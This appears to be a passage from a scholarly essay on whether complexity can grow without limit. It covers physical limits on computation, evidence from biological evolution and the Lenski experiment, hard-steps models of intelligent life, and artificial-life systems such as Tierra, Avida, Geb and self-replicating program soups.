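In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do if only the laws of physics limited it. He started from Margolus and Levitin's proof, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, that a system with average energy $E$ needs at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state ($\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant). A computer can therefore perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations a second. Converting one kilogram entirely into energy gives $9\times10^{16}$ joules, which allows about $5.4\times10^{50}$ operations a second.

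Lloyd estimated the memory of this computer at $2.1\times10^{31}$ bits. Its contents would be radiation at almost 600 million degrees, which he compared to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would take slightly more power than the Sun puts out. A less extreme computer, a kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus, could hold about $10^{25}$ bits and perform about $10^{40}$ operations a second.

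Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, argues that energy alone does not limit computing speed. He constructs theoretical quantum systems whose speed grows without limit relative to their energy. Deriving a speed limit, he argues, also requires assumptions about how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel. His objection weakens Lloyd's figure for speed but does not affect the figure for memory.

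A more general ceiling on memory is the Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. A sphere of radius $R$ that contains energy $E$ can hold at most

$$I \le \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c\ln 2}$$

bits, where $c$ is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this comes to about $1.6\times10^{42}$ bits, far above Lloyd's estimate. The bound falls as the sphere shrinks. If the kilogram collapsed into a black hole, it could hold only $3.8\times10^{16}$ bits.

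A limited region with limited energy therefore has a finite number of distinguishable states, as the repetition argument requires. But Lloyd's computer would need around $10^{6\times10^{30}}$ years to go through all its states, so exact repetition would never be a practical problem.

A finite system reaches its maximum complexity long before it runs out of new things to produce. Nothing in a memory of $I$ bits can have a Kolmogorov complexity much above $I$, or functional information above $I$. A system of fixed size could keep producing new things for longer than any star will last without any of them being more complex than the last. To keep growing in complexity by these measures, it needs more memory and eventually more matter. Even so, Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter could hold more than a million billion times as many bits as the human genome, which holds about six billion.

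### Why exponential growth in resources must end

Nothing travels faster than light, so after $t$ years an expanding civilisation can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of $t$ light-years. The volume of that sphere is proportional to $t^3$, so its growth rate is $3/t$ a year, which is 3% after 100 years and 0.3% after 1,000 years. Exponential growth at any constant rate eventually overtakes that volume. Over very long distances, the expansion of the universe makes the limit tighter.

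Suppose a fleet of computers uses 100 gigawatts and its power use grows at a constant rate. The table shows how long it would take for the fleet to need all the sunlight that reaches Earth ($1.7\times10^{17}$ watts), the Sun's whole output ($3.8\times10^{26}$ watts), and the output of a hundred billion Suns, roughly one for every star in the Milky Way.

| Growth in power use | Sunlight reaching Earth | The Sun | A hundred billion Suns |
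|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 485 years | 1,214 years | 2,070 years |
| 30% a year | 55 years | 137 years | 233 years |
| Doubling every year | 21 years | 52 years | 88 years |

The last column is impossible at all three rates, because the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across. At 30% a year, the fleet would need a hundred billion Suns after 233 years, but by then it could have reached perhaps 200,000 stars, most of them dimmer than the Sun.

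Better efficiency delays the ceiling but doesn't remove it. If the fleet's computing grew 30% a year while its power use stayed the same, the 200-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimate would be used up in about 20 years, and even a billionfold gain would be used up in about 79.

### "Unbounded" and "no ceiling in sight"

In mathematics, a quantity is unbounded if it eventually passes every finite level. The complexity of a system confined to a finite region cannot be unbounded in this sense, at least when measured by Kolmogorov complexity or functional information. The complexity of a system that kept expanding through an infinite universe might be, but the system's memory would grow no faster than the cube of time, assuming matter is spread fairly evenly. The claim that there is "no ceiling in sight" is much weaker, and means only that the limits are too far away to affect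 the outcome in question.

Good's argument requires only that minds far above the human level be possible, and none of these physical limits is known to rule them out. Singular growth, in which a quantity becomes infinite in a finite time, is physically impossible if that quantity depends on memory or energy, but a model of it can still describe a period of acceleration before resources run short.

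Gould's argument doesn't depend on either claim. His random walk explains why the most complex organisms have become more complex so far, and that explanation would remain valid if maximum complexity later stopped rising. Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion depend on obstacles that slow improvement soon, such as the ceiling on conventional chips or the time each generation takes. The ultimate limits are too distant to support those doubts.

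Only the view that complexity could grow forever without exploding literally requires unboundedness. Its supporters can avoid the problem by claiming only effective open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues' definition needs a similar qualification, because a closed deterministic system can't keep surprising an observer who remembers its whole cycle.

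## Does natural evolution push towards complexity and minds?

Physical limits allow organisms far more complex than any alive today, but evolution may not tend to produce them. The rise of complex organisms fits both Gould's drunkard's walk and a walk with a bias towards greater complexity, and the palaeontologist Daniel McShea developed ways to tell the two apart.

### Passive and driven trends

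McShea calls a trend driven if most lineages gain complexity more often than they lose it. He calls it passive if gains and losses are about equally common and the group only spreads away from a lower limit. Biologists use three main tests:

- Check the simplest members of the group. In a driven trend they usually become more complex along with the rest, while in a passive one they stay where they were.
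- Compare ancestors with their descendants and count the increases and decreases.
- Look at a subgroup well above the lower limit. Its species should spread about evenly in both directions if the trend is passive, but lean towards high complexity, as the whole group does, if it is driven.

Simple organisms such as bacteria still exist, which suggests that the trend towards complexity across life as a whole is passive. This is weak evidence, because a general push towards complexity could still leave some lineages simple.

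Comparing ancestors with descendants is more direct, but requires a measure that works on fossils. McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, defines complexity as the number of different kinds of parts, or of interactions among them, whether or not they do anything useful. Backbones suit this measure because vertebrae form a series of comparable parts. A fish's vertebrae are nearly alike, while a mammal's vary a great deal.

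According to Discover's *Onward and Upward?*, McShea measured the differences among vertebrae along six dimensions. He compared ancestors with descendants about 30 million years apart in squirrels, ruminants, camels, whales and pangolins. Most comparisons showed no significant change. The few that did were as likely to show a decrease in complexity as an increase, according to The University Record's *Evolution may not mean more complexity, researcher says*.

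This result is what we would expect from a passive trend, but it comes from five groups of mammals and one part of the body. Complexity must also have risen somewhere between fish and mammals. McShea reviewed other fossil evidence and found increases that later stopped. The variety of leg pairs in aquatic arthropods, for example, rose for about the first half of the past 540 million years and then levelled off. For animals as a whole, he found good evidence of a trend only early in that period, and only in one of the four types of complexity he distinguished.

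Later work on mammals found more of a push towards complexity. In 2019 Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce tested seven explanations for the complexity of mammal backbones. *Mammal backbones shine a light on the evolution of complexity* reports that they found distinct jumps in complexity and could easily reject a steady increase. The Stephanie Pierce Lab links the major jumps to increases in aerobic capacity, first in the cynodonts, the group that includes the ancestors of mammals, and later in a large branch of placental mammals.

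Biologists have since estimated the vertebral counts of ancestral mammals from those of 1,136 living species. Increases in complexity significantly outnumbered decreases. But when the researchers looked within subgroups, they could attribute only about a quarter to a third of the overall lean towards high complexity to a driven trend. Estimates based only on living species are also least reliable when a trend exists, so the fossil comparisons still matter. The evidence suggests that evolution pushes towards complexity in some groups, but not across animals in general.

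### A tendency for parts to become different

McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon argue in their 2010 book *Biology's First Law* that diversity and complexity tend to rise in any system with variation and heredity, unless selection or some other constraint prevents it. They call this the zero-force evolutionary law, and by complexity they mean differences among an organism's parts.

Suppose an animal has two identical vertebrae, and at each step chance mutations make each one 0.1 millimetres longer or shorter, independently of the other. After 100 steps their lengths typically differ by about 1.4 millimetres, and after 10,000 steps by about 14. The difference grows even though nothing favours it, because there are many more ways for two parts to be unequal than equal.

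If the law is right, the vertebrae in the backbones McShea studied should have become less alike over 30 million years, but they didn't. Selection probably kept them similar enough to work together.

The main objection to measuring complexity by the variety of parts is that variety is not function. A wrecked car has at least as many different parts as a working one. McShea had already defended his measure against this objection in 1996. He argued that biologists often don't know what a part does, and that they must measure complexity and function separately to find out whether complex bodies work better. A definition based on human abilities would also automatically rank humans highest.

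This is a good defence of the measure, but it doesn't show that the law pushes evolution towards minds. Random differences among nerve cells are more likely to ruin a brain than to improve it. The law may still help explain where the raw material for new functions comes from. In an ancestor of apes and Old World monkeys, for instance, a gene for a light-sensitive pigment was duplicated, and the two copies diverged until the animals carrying them could tell red from green.

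### Bacteria that have not stopped improving

Fossils rarely show whether organisms would eventually stop improving in an unchanging environment. Richard Lenski began testing this in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* descended from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into a fresh flask with a little glucose, which allows between six and seven generations. They freeze samples so they can later revive an ancestor and make it compete with its descendants. Relative fitness is the ratio of their growth rates in that competition.

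In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to 50,000 generations of results. One was a hyperbola, which levels off at a ceiling. The other was a power law, which keeps rising ever more slowly:

$$w(t)=(1+bt)^a$$

Here $w$ is fitness relative to the ancestor and $t$ is the number of generations. The power law fitted better. When the researchers fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted the later results well, while the hyperbola predicted too little improvement. The table uses $a=0.095$ and $b=0.00515$, which are close to their estimates.

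| Generations | Fitness relative to the ancestor |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.46 |
| 40,000 | 1.66 |
| 50,000 | 1.70 |
| 1 million | 2.25 |
| 2.5 billion | 4.7 |

Fitness rises by 46% of the ancestor's level in the first 10,000 generations, but by less than 4% of that level in the 10,000 before generation 50,000. In 2015 Lenski's group extended the measurements to 60,000 generations and found fitness still rising much as the power law predicted. In 2024 Alejandro Couce and colleagues reported that beneficial mutations had become rarer as the bacteria adapted, which helps explain the slowdown. The experiment has now run for more than 75,000 generations. Its results don't rule out a ceiling on fitness far above the present level, and even without a ceiling, improvement this slow is very different from runaway growth.

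Populations can also become fitter without becoming more complex. All twelve populations lost the ability to live on ribose, a sugar that the flasks don't contain, and over 50,000 generations their genomes shrank by more than 1% on average. One population did gain a new ability after about 31,500 generations, when it began to consume citrate, an ingredient of the broth, in the presence of oxygen. A duplication had placed a copy of an existing gene next to a switch that is active when oxygen is present. The other eleven populations lived under the same conditions but did not evolve this ability.

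Lenski's flasks are a very simple environment, so they are a poor guide to whether a richer one would favour complexity. He has also studied digital organisms, which researchers can reward directly for performing complex functions.

### A proposed law of increasing functional information

Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues proposed a more general law in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*. They argue that a system's functional information will increase if many configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. They apply this to atoms in stars and to minerals as well as organisms, since lasting a long time can count as a function.

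Suppose the system is a chain of 20 letters, with four possible letters at each position, and its function is to stick to some target molecule. There are $4^{20}$ possible chains, or $2^{40}$. Suppose $2^{20}$ of them, about a million, stick at least weakly, and only 16 stick strongly. Then

$$I_{\text{weak}}=-\log_2\frac{2^{20}}{2^{40}}=20\text{ bits},\qquad I_{\text{strong}}=-\log_2\frac{2^{4}}{2^{40}}=36\text{ bits}.$$

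If selection replaces weak chains with strong ones, functional information rises from 20 bits to 36. It can't exceed 40 bits unless the chains get longer.

The example also shows why the law is less informative than it sounds. Fewer configurations perform a function well than perform it passably, so functional information rises almost by definition whenever selection improves performance. The law doesn't determine which functions selection will favour. A parasite that loses its gut may gain functional information for living inside its host while its body becomes simpler. If the target molecule changes, the chain's functional information may fall to zero.

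The law also does not imply endless growth. Hazen and Wong argued in 2024 that the evolution of minerals is bounded because only a limited number of combinations of elements form stable crystals. Functional information is useful for measuring what selection has achieved, but the law gives no reason to expect minds unless something already favours them.

### Assembly theory and its critics

Researchers use assembly theory to look for signs of selection in objects themselves. An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, when anything already built can be reused. ABRACADABRA has 11 letters, so building it one letter at a time takes ten joins. Its assembly index is only seven because ABRA can be reused. Three joins make ABRA, three more extend it to ABRACAD, and one more attaches a second ABRA.

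In 2023 Abhishek Sharma, Leroy Cronin, Sara Walker and colleagues combined this index with the number of copies:

$$A=\sum_i e^{a_i}\,\frac{n_i-1}{N_T}$$

For each kind of object $i$, $a_i$ is its assembly index and $n_i$ is the number of copies, while $N_T$ is the total number of objects. A single copy adds nothing, because it could be an accident. Among 1,000 molecules, 100 copies of a molecule with index 5 add about 15 to the total, while 100 copies of a molecule with index 15 add more than 300,000. The reasoning is that chance seldom makes the same complicated thing many times, so a high total is evidence of selection. In earlier experiments on about a hundred molecules, Cronin's group found indices above roughly 15 only in samples that came from living things.

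In critiques published in 2024, Hector Zenil, who helped prove the theorem about undecidability and open-ended evolution, and several colleagues argued that the assembly index is a standard kind of data compression, which shortens a file by referring back to repeated pieces, and so adds nothing to existing measures that approximate Kolmogorov complexity. They also reported that ordinary compression algorithms distinguish living from non-living samples at least as well as the index does. Hazen and colleagues calculated that some molecular units in minerals that form without life have indices well above 15.

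Defenders of the theory replied that the index ranks some objects differently from the compression methods, and that computing it exactly is much harder than running them. They added that the theory requires many copies and a physical measurement, so a calculated index for part of a crystal is not a counterexample.

The reply shows that the index is not identical to the usual compression algorithms, but not that it detects life better than they do. Showing that would require blind tests on many more samples, especially complex ones not produced by life. Even then, evidence that selection acted in the past would not imply that it will produce anything more complex in the future.

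### Two brakes on complexity

Selection can preserve a description only if copying errors don't destroy it first. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971. Suppose a sequence has $L$ letters, each with a chance $u$ of a copying error, and reproduces $\sigma$ times as fast as its mutants. A copy is perfect with probability $(1-u)^L$, so the sequence persists only if

$$\sigma(1-u)^L>1,\qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad L<\frac{\ln\sigma}{u}.$$

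With a tenfold advantage and a 1% error rate per letter, the limit is about 230 letters. At 200 letters, 13% of copies are perfect, and the advantage more than makes up for the losses. At 300 letters, only 5% are perfect, and the population loses the sequence even though no other sequence reproduces faster.

This created a problem for early life. Accurate copying needs enzymes, but the genes for those enzymes are probably longer than inaccurate copying could maintain. More accurate copying raises the limit. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 allows a genome of about 23,000 letters, and a rate of 1 in 10 billion, roughly that of *E. coli*, allows one about 5,000 times as long as the *E. coli* genome. Many mutations are also harmless, so the limit applies only to the letters where a mutation does harm. Copying errors therefore severely limit the genomes of the first replicators, but are a much weaker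 limit for organisms that can repair their DNA.

The other limit on the evolution of complexity is that organisms with more traits adapt more slowly, an effect called the cost of complexity. In a model that the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1930, a mutation shifts an organism's traits a fixed distance in a random direction, and it helps if it brings them closer to the best combination. If the shift is a fifth of the distance to that combination, the chance that it helps is about 31% with 25 traits, 16% with 100 and only 2% with 400. In 2000 the biologist H. Allen Orr used the model to calculate that doubling the number of traits at least halves the rate of adaptation.

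But Fisher's model assumes that every mutation affects every trait. Geneticists have found that most genes in yeast, roundworms and mice affect only a small share of the traits measured. Evolution can then improve some parts of an organism without disturbing the rest, much as Ashby's tester saved time by checking components separately. The cost of complexity therefore depends partly on how organisms are organised, which can itself evolve.

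### Major transitions and hard steps

Some of the largest increases in complexity came from major transitions, in which separate individuals merged into larger ones. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed eight transitions in 1995, including the origins of chromosomes, eukaryotic cells and multicellular bodies. Eukaryotic cells probably arose when a bacterium began living inside an archaeon, another kind of microbe.

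These transitions do not form a steady progression towards minds. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) point out in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that lists that count every new kind of individual include naked mole-rat colonies and the Portuguese man o' war, neither of which has anything to do with human origins. The same lists leave out human language, which was on the original list.

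In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to estimate how likely minds are from when humans appeared, about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. If evolution usually produced observers much faster than that, he argued, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. He saw no direct connection between how long evolution takes and how long stars live, so he thought it would be a strange coincidence if the two were usually about equal. He concluded that evolution usually takes far longer than a star's lifetime to produce observers. Most suitable planets would then never produce them, and the few that did would usually do so late.

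Carter attributed the delay to "hard steps", each of which would typically take longer than the time available. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the expected timing. If a planet stays habitable for a time $t_h$ and happens to complete all $n$ steps, the average date of step $m$ is

$$\langle t_m\rangle=\frac{m\,t_h}{n+1}.$$

More recent estimates give Earth a habitable life of five or six billion years. If it is 5.7 billion years and there are four steps, the steps would occur on average 1.1, 2.3, 3.4 and 4.6 billion years after the planet forms. The last date is close to Earth's present age.

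The dates provide almost no evidence about how rare minds are. If each of the four steps would take 100 billion years on average, about one planet in 2.4 million would complete them all in time. If each would take a trillion years, about one in 23 billion would. On the planets that succeeded, the steps would occur at nearly the same average dates in both cases.

Watson also adjusts the model for slow changes in the planet. Oxygen took roughly half a billion years to build up in the atmosphere after photosynthesis began to produce it, and more than a billion years separated the first eukaryotes from the upheavals that preceded large animals. If the next step had to wait until each of these periods ended, the best fit falls from four hard steps to two or three, one of which is the emergence of humans.

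Mills and colleagues argue that there may be no hard steps at all. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotic cells, animal multicellularity and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which suggests that it was improbable. They offer two other explanations:

- The first lineage to make the step may have prevented others from repeating it, by filling the available niche or by destroying the conditions that made the step possible. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for instance, ended the kind of atmosphere in which life began.
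- The step may have happened several times, with only one lineage surviving. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago, more than 900 million years after the ancestors of plants did. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, and if they had lived and died out in the distant past, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.

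They also explain the timing differently. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago. For the first 91% of Earth's history, no animal like us could have lived here. We may have evolved late because Earth was not habitable for us earlier, rather than because each evolutionary step was improbable.

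This is a strong reply to Carter, who dismissed the possibility of such a delay. But photosynthesis produced the oxygen, so if photosynthesis was itself a hard step, the late arrival of breathable air still depended on luck. Mills and colleagues claim only to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

### What evidence would show how likely minds are

Earth's history can't settle this alone because, as Shulman and Bostrom pointed out, only a species that has evolved intelligence can ask.

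A second, independent origin of life would be much better evidence. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that life starts on half of all suitable planets or on one in a billion. If Mars was suitable and life started there independently, the odds would shift to 500 million to one in favour of the first view. Rocks might have carried microbes between Earth and Mars, but a different genetic code or different basic molecules would be good evidence that Martian life had a separate origin.

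Even then, the discovery would show only that life starts easily. To learn about the later steps, astronomers can look for oxygen in the atmospheres of planets around other stars. Watson expects them to find almost none, because he considers oxygen-releasing photosynthesis a good candidate for a hard step. If there are no hard steps, most planets with life that stay habitable long enough should develop oxygen. Lifeless chemistry can also produce oxygen, so he recommends searching for methane too. The two gases react with each other, so finding both would mean that something keeps replacing them.

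Estimating the chance that minds evolve would require counting the planets that have complex life and those that also have technology, which no instrument can yet do. If astronomers could examine 1,000 planets with animals and found technology on none, the chance per planet would probably be below 0.3%.

Intelligence has evolved repeatedly in animals, which is some evidence that evolution pushes towards minds, but much weaker evidence that it pushes towards a species that does science. Mills and colleagues note that crows use tools and that most ingredients of human intelligence exist in other species. They add that humans may look unique partly because they drove close relatives such as Neanderthals to extinction, though researchers dispute this.

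### Culture and evolved open-endedness

Evolution may also have become more open-ended over time. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, by Borg, Buskell and colleagues, takes up a 2019 argument by Howard Pattee and Hiroki Sayama that life gradually acquired the conditions for greater open-endedness. Examples include brains, new senses, larger cooperative groups and human language, which evolved from simpler and less open-ended forms of communication. With language, people can combine a small set of symbols into an unlimited number of messages, so they can describe things nobody has yet seen or made.

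Borg and colleagues argue that human culture is a second open-ended system, which grew out of genetic evolution. They define culture as information that individuals pass on through social learning. Culture can change much faster than genes because a person can learn from many people besides their parents, and can adopt, combine and abandon ideas within a single lifetime.

Many animals have culture too, but Borg and colleagues consider it bounded. When a chimpanzee learns to fish for termites with a blade of grass, others may have drawn its attention to the termites and the grass. But Borg and colleagues favour the theory that it largely reinvents the technique using abilities that any chimpanzee has. Apes rarely copy anything they couldn't have invented alone, so they can't build far on one another's inventions.

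People can build on each other's inventions. Borg and colleagues imagine a group that catches fish by hitting them with rocks. Someone throws the rock, someone else ties a fibre to it to pull it back, and later generations join many fibres into a net. Each step depends on the ones before it, and people can also combine separate traditions into something new.

One experiment suggests that captive apes can learn socially beyond what they would have worked out alone, so the boundary may be less sharp than the theory implies. A few hundred thousand years of growth also can't prove that human culture has no limit, because that claim covers its future too. But the evidence of a push is much stronger in human culture than in the fossil record. Gould exempted culture from his argument against progress because people pass what they learn directly to others.

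Borg and colleagues suggest that the key change was the ability to copy know-how (the details of how to do or make something), probably with help from language and teaching. If they are right, a species can be good at solving problems and still have a culture that never develops much. Intelligence might then be common on planets with animals, while science is rare.

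## Has artificial life produced growth that does not level off?

Evolution on Earth has run only once, and most of the organisms left no trace. Researchers in artificial life can rerun a digital world from the same start, change one rule at a time and examine every ancestor. They have run such experiments since the 1950s, and they usually see a burst of new forms followed by a long period in which nothing more complex appears.

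### Numbers and programs that copy themselves

The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first known experiments of this kind in Princeton in 1953. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes and re-implements his system. Its world was a row of up to 512 cells, each empty or containing a whole number, and the numbers copied themselves along the row. A 4, for instance, made a copy four cells to its right. If that cell already held a −3, the 4 also made a copy three cells to its left. A separate rule settled collisions between copies.

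Some numbers formed patterns whose members could reproduce only together. Barricelli reported patterns that repaired damage and others that lived as parasites. But in his large runs, which lasted up to 5,000 generations, one simple pattern took over and the row settled into a repeating cycle. He claimed to have solved this by using different collision rules in different regions, or by exchanging segments between separate worlds.

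The ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra around 1990 and seeded it with a hand-written program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. Programs competed for memory and processor time, and copying sometimes introduced errors. Parasites of only 45 instructions soon evolved. They had lost their copying code and ran their neighbours' instead. Other programs then evolved to take processor time from the parasites. Tierra produced a surprising ecology, but selection favoured simpler organisms because shorter programs could finish copying themselves sooner. One self-sufficient replicator evolved to just 22 instructions.

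Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, removed the advantage of being short by giving each program processor time in proportion to its length. Programs then grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526. To test whether they had also become more complex, Standish estimated the fraction of all possible programs that would behave the same way, a measure closely related to functional information. Suppose an 80-instruction program would behave the same whatever instructions were in 20 of its positions. Only the other 60 matter, so its complexity is 60 instructions. Each of Tierra's 32 possible instructions takes five bits, so this equals 300 bits.

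By this measure, complexity did not grow. The ancestor scored about 70 instructions, while every sampled program type that first appeared in the last two-thirds of the run scored below 44. One of these was 397 instructions long but scored about 34. Most of the added length had no effect on behaviour.

This was a single run, and Standish acknowledged that a longer one might eventually use the idle code. The measurement also depends on what counts as the same behaviour. He tested programs in pairs, so he might have missed abilities that appear only when three or more interact. Still, his result is a good reason not to treat longer genomes as evidence of greater complexity.

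### Avida and the value of intermediate steps

Avida is a later digital world in which programs earn extra processor time by performing calculations. In a 2003 paper, *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used it to study how a difficult function can evolve. They started with a program that could copy itself but could not perform any logical functions. They rewarded nine such functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-digit binary numbers and marks the positions where they match.

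The shortest known program for EQU takes 19 instructions. With 26 instructions to choose from, there are almost $10^{27}$ programs of that length, so blind search would be hopeless. Yet EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded the eight simpler functions, and in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU.

EQU still evolved in some populations when any one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded, so no particular one was essential. In the lineage that the researchers studied most closely, a mutation that cut fitness by more than half was necessary for the next mutation to complete EQU.

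This is a clear case of evolution increasing functional complexity. It also shows why Ashby's point about testing parts separately matters, because the rewards for simpler functions let selection keep useful parts before the whole worked. But the researchers chose which functions to reward, and once a program can perform all nine, it can improve only by becoming more efficient at copying itself or calculating. A longer list would raise this limit but not remove it, so continued growth would depend on researchers adding more functions.

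### How to test whether a system is open-ended

Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard proposed a test in the early 1990s that doesn't require a list of useful functions. It records how long each component of a system, such as a gene, stays in use. Researchers also run a "shadow" version of the world, in which births, deaths and mutations happen at the same rates but organisms survive purely by chance. If genes in the shadow world almost never last beyond 200 steps, a gene that lasts 5,000 steps in the real one is probably useful. A system counts as open-ended if newly useful components keep appearing and total adaptive activity keeps growing. The fossil record passes the test, but the first digital worlds that Bedau, Packard and colleagues tried did not.

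Channon's Geb was the first artificial system to pass the test. Its organisms live on a grid, and each has a neural network that develops from its genes. They can move, turn, fight and reproduce. Channon sets no goal for them, so what helps an organism survive depends on what the others are doing.

Passing the test shows that useful genes keep arriving, but not that organisms become more complex. In 2019 Channon measured complexity by the variety of adaptive genes in a single individual. When he enlarged only the world or only the maximum size of the neural networks, the complexity of the most complex individual levelled off. When he enlarged both, it kept rising as far as he could test, but only with the logarithm of their size. Each doubling of both limits therefore adds about the same amount, and ten more such increases would need a world and networks about a thousand times larger.

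Geb is probably the best evidence so far that an artificial system's complexity need not level off. But that complexity's growth depends on the experimenter supplying an ever larger world, and it is so slow that it gives little support to the idea of runaway growth.

The MODES toolbox, which Emily Dolson and colleagues published in 2019, measures four kinds of open-endedness separately: whether a population keeps changing, whether it produces types that have never appeared before, whether its most complex member becomes more complex, and how diverse it is. It ignores organisms whose lineages soon die out, because most new mutants are failures. Since the toolbox measures novelty and complexity separately, researchers who use it can't easily present endless novelty as endless growth in complexity.

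Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham doubt that any fixed set of measures is enough. They argue that an open-ended system will eventually move outside the model that a measure was based on. They examined eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which strings of symbols act as small programs that operate on one another. The strings evolved several new ways of coping with parasites. Stepney and Hickinbotham began with general measures but had to design more specific ones to analyse the innovations they found.

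Their argument follows naturally from Banzhaf and colleagues' account of emergence. It also weakens negative results, because a measure that has levelled off may track the wrong property. But it doesn't help establish a positive result, because a researcher who claims that complexity is still growing must eventually say what is growing and how to measure it.

### Taylor's five requirements

Tests can show that a system has stopped producing anything new, but not why. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argued that variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction are not enough. He proposed five requirements:

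- Individuals must survive long enough to reproduce. Von Neumann's self-reproducing patterns are too fragile because a neighbour can easily disrupt them. Tierra and Avida stop programs from overwriting one another, which keeps them alive but limits how they can interact.
- The world must allow a practically unlimited range of organisms and interactions. Most digital organisms can evolve new calculations, but they can't evolve new senses or new ways of acting on their surroundings.
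- Individuals must be able to have offspring more complex than themselves. Von Neumann's design makes this possible for a single parent. Organisms can also merge or exchange genes, but few artificial worlds have explored this.
- Mutations must often lead from one viable organism to another that is about as fit or fitter. Otherwise evolution gets stuck.
- Something must keep driving the population to change, such as competitors that are themselves evolving.

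Taylor claimed that these requirements are both necessary and sufficient. That claim is hard to test because phrases such as "practically unlimited" are vague. If a world that seemed to meet all five requirements stopped producing anything new, a defender could say that it had not really met one of them. The list is more useful for diagnosing why a system levels off. For example, Avida loses most of its drive when its programs run out of functions to learn, and Barricelli's row of numbers had too few possible interactions.

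When Taylor wrote, no artificial system had produced new forms interesting enough to make its researchers unwilling to switch it off. Researchers responded by adding more rewards or more species, or by starting without any organisms.

### Self-replicators from random programs

Ray and the designers of Avida started with a hand-written program. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) instead filled a digital "soup" with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each. They treated each string as a program in BFF, an extension of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. Its ten instructions move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and make loops.

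In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random and joins each pair end to end. It runs the joined string for at most 8,192 steps, during which the code can overwrite itself and its partner. It then cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the soup. The system has no fitness function, which would score programs and reward the best.

The soup was mostly noise at first. In about 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicators took over within 16,000 epochs. A typical replicator loops through its own code and copies it byte by byte over its partner's code. In one run the researchers traced in detail, the first replicator appeared after 2,355 epochs, but stray zeros interfered with it and a different family of replicators later took over.

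The researchers ran several checks to find out where the replicators came from:

- Without any background mutations, takeovers happened about as often.
- Only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within 128 epochs, so a lucky starting string was rarely the explanation.
- When they planted one working replicator at the start, it led to a takeover within 128 epochs in 22% of runs.

They concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

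The choice of language made a large difference. In one version of the programming language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over in nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, replicators never appeared, even after billions of program executions, although hand-written ones spread quickly. The shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. They suspect that this is too long for one to arise by chance.

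Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also reported that increasingly complex dynamics continue after a takeover, with several different replicators still competing in a Forth soup after 20,000 steps. But their measure of complexity, high-order entropy, mainly detects copying. It subtracts an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity per byte from the ordinary entropy of the bytes. A soup of random bytes scores about zero, and one filled with copies of the same string scores high, even if that string is meaningless. A rise therefore shows that something has spread, but not that it has become better at anything.

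### Why random sampling can be faster

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in July 2026, shares two of its five authors with the 2024 paper. It presents a detector that can recognise a single replicator before it spreads. The detector runs a program next to random bytes, then runs the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and continues for five generations in each of several independent chains. The program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reliably survive.

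They used the detector to compare the soup with processes in which programs never interact. The table shows the average number of programs they had to test to find the first replicator.

| Source of programs | Programs tested | Compared with the soup |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million | – |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million | about 6 times as many |
| Random bytes, at the frequencies the soup writes | 1.7 million | about a third |
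| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 | about an eleventh |
| The same, with the number 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 | about a fiftieth |

The large gains come from putting more instructions in the random programs. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions in the 2024 version, so a uniformly random program has two or three instructions on average. A program with even odds of an instruction at each position has about 32. The number 64 helps because it can start the two pointers exactly one program length apart, which lines them up for copying.

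The two papers' findings are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. If one random program in 29 million is a replicator, a soup of 131,072 has less than a 0.5% chance of containing one at the start. The 2024 paper was therefore right that starting strings rarely explain a takeover, although the two papers used slightly different versions of the language. But it did not compare the soup with a process that keeps drawing new random programs.

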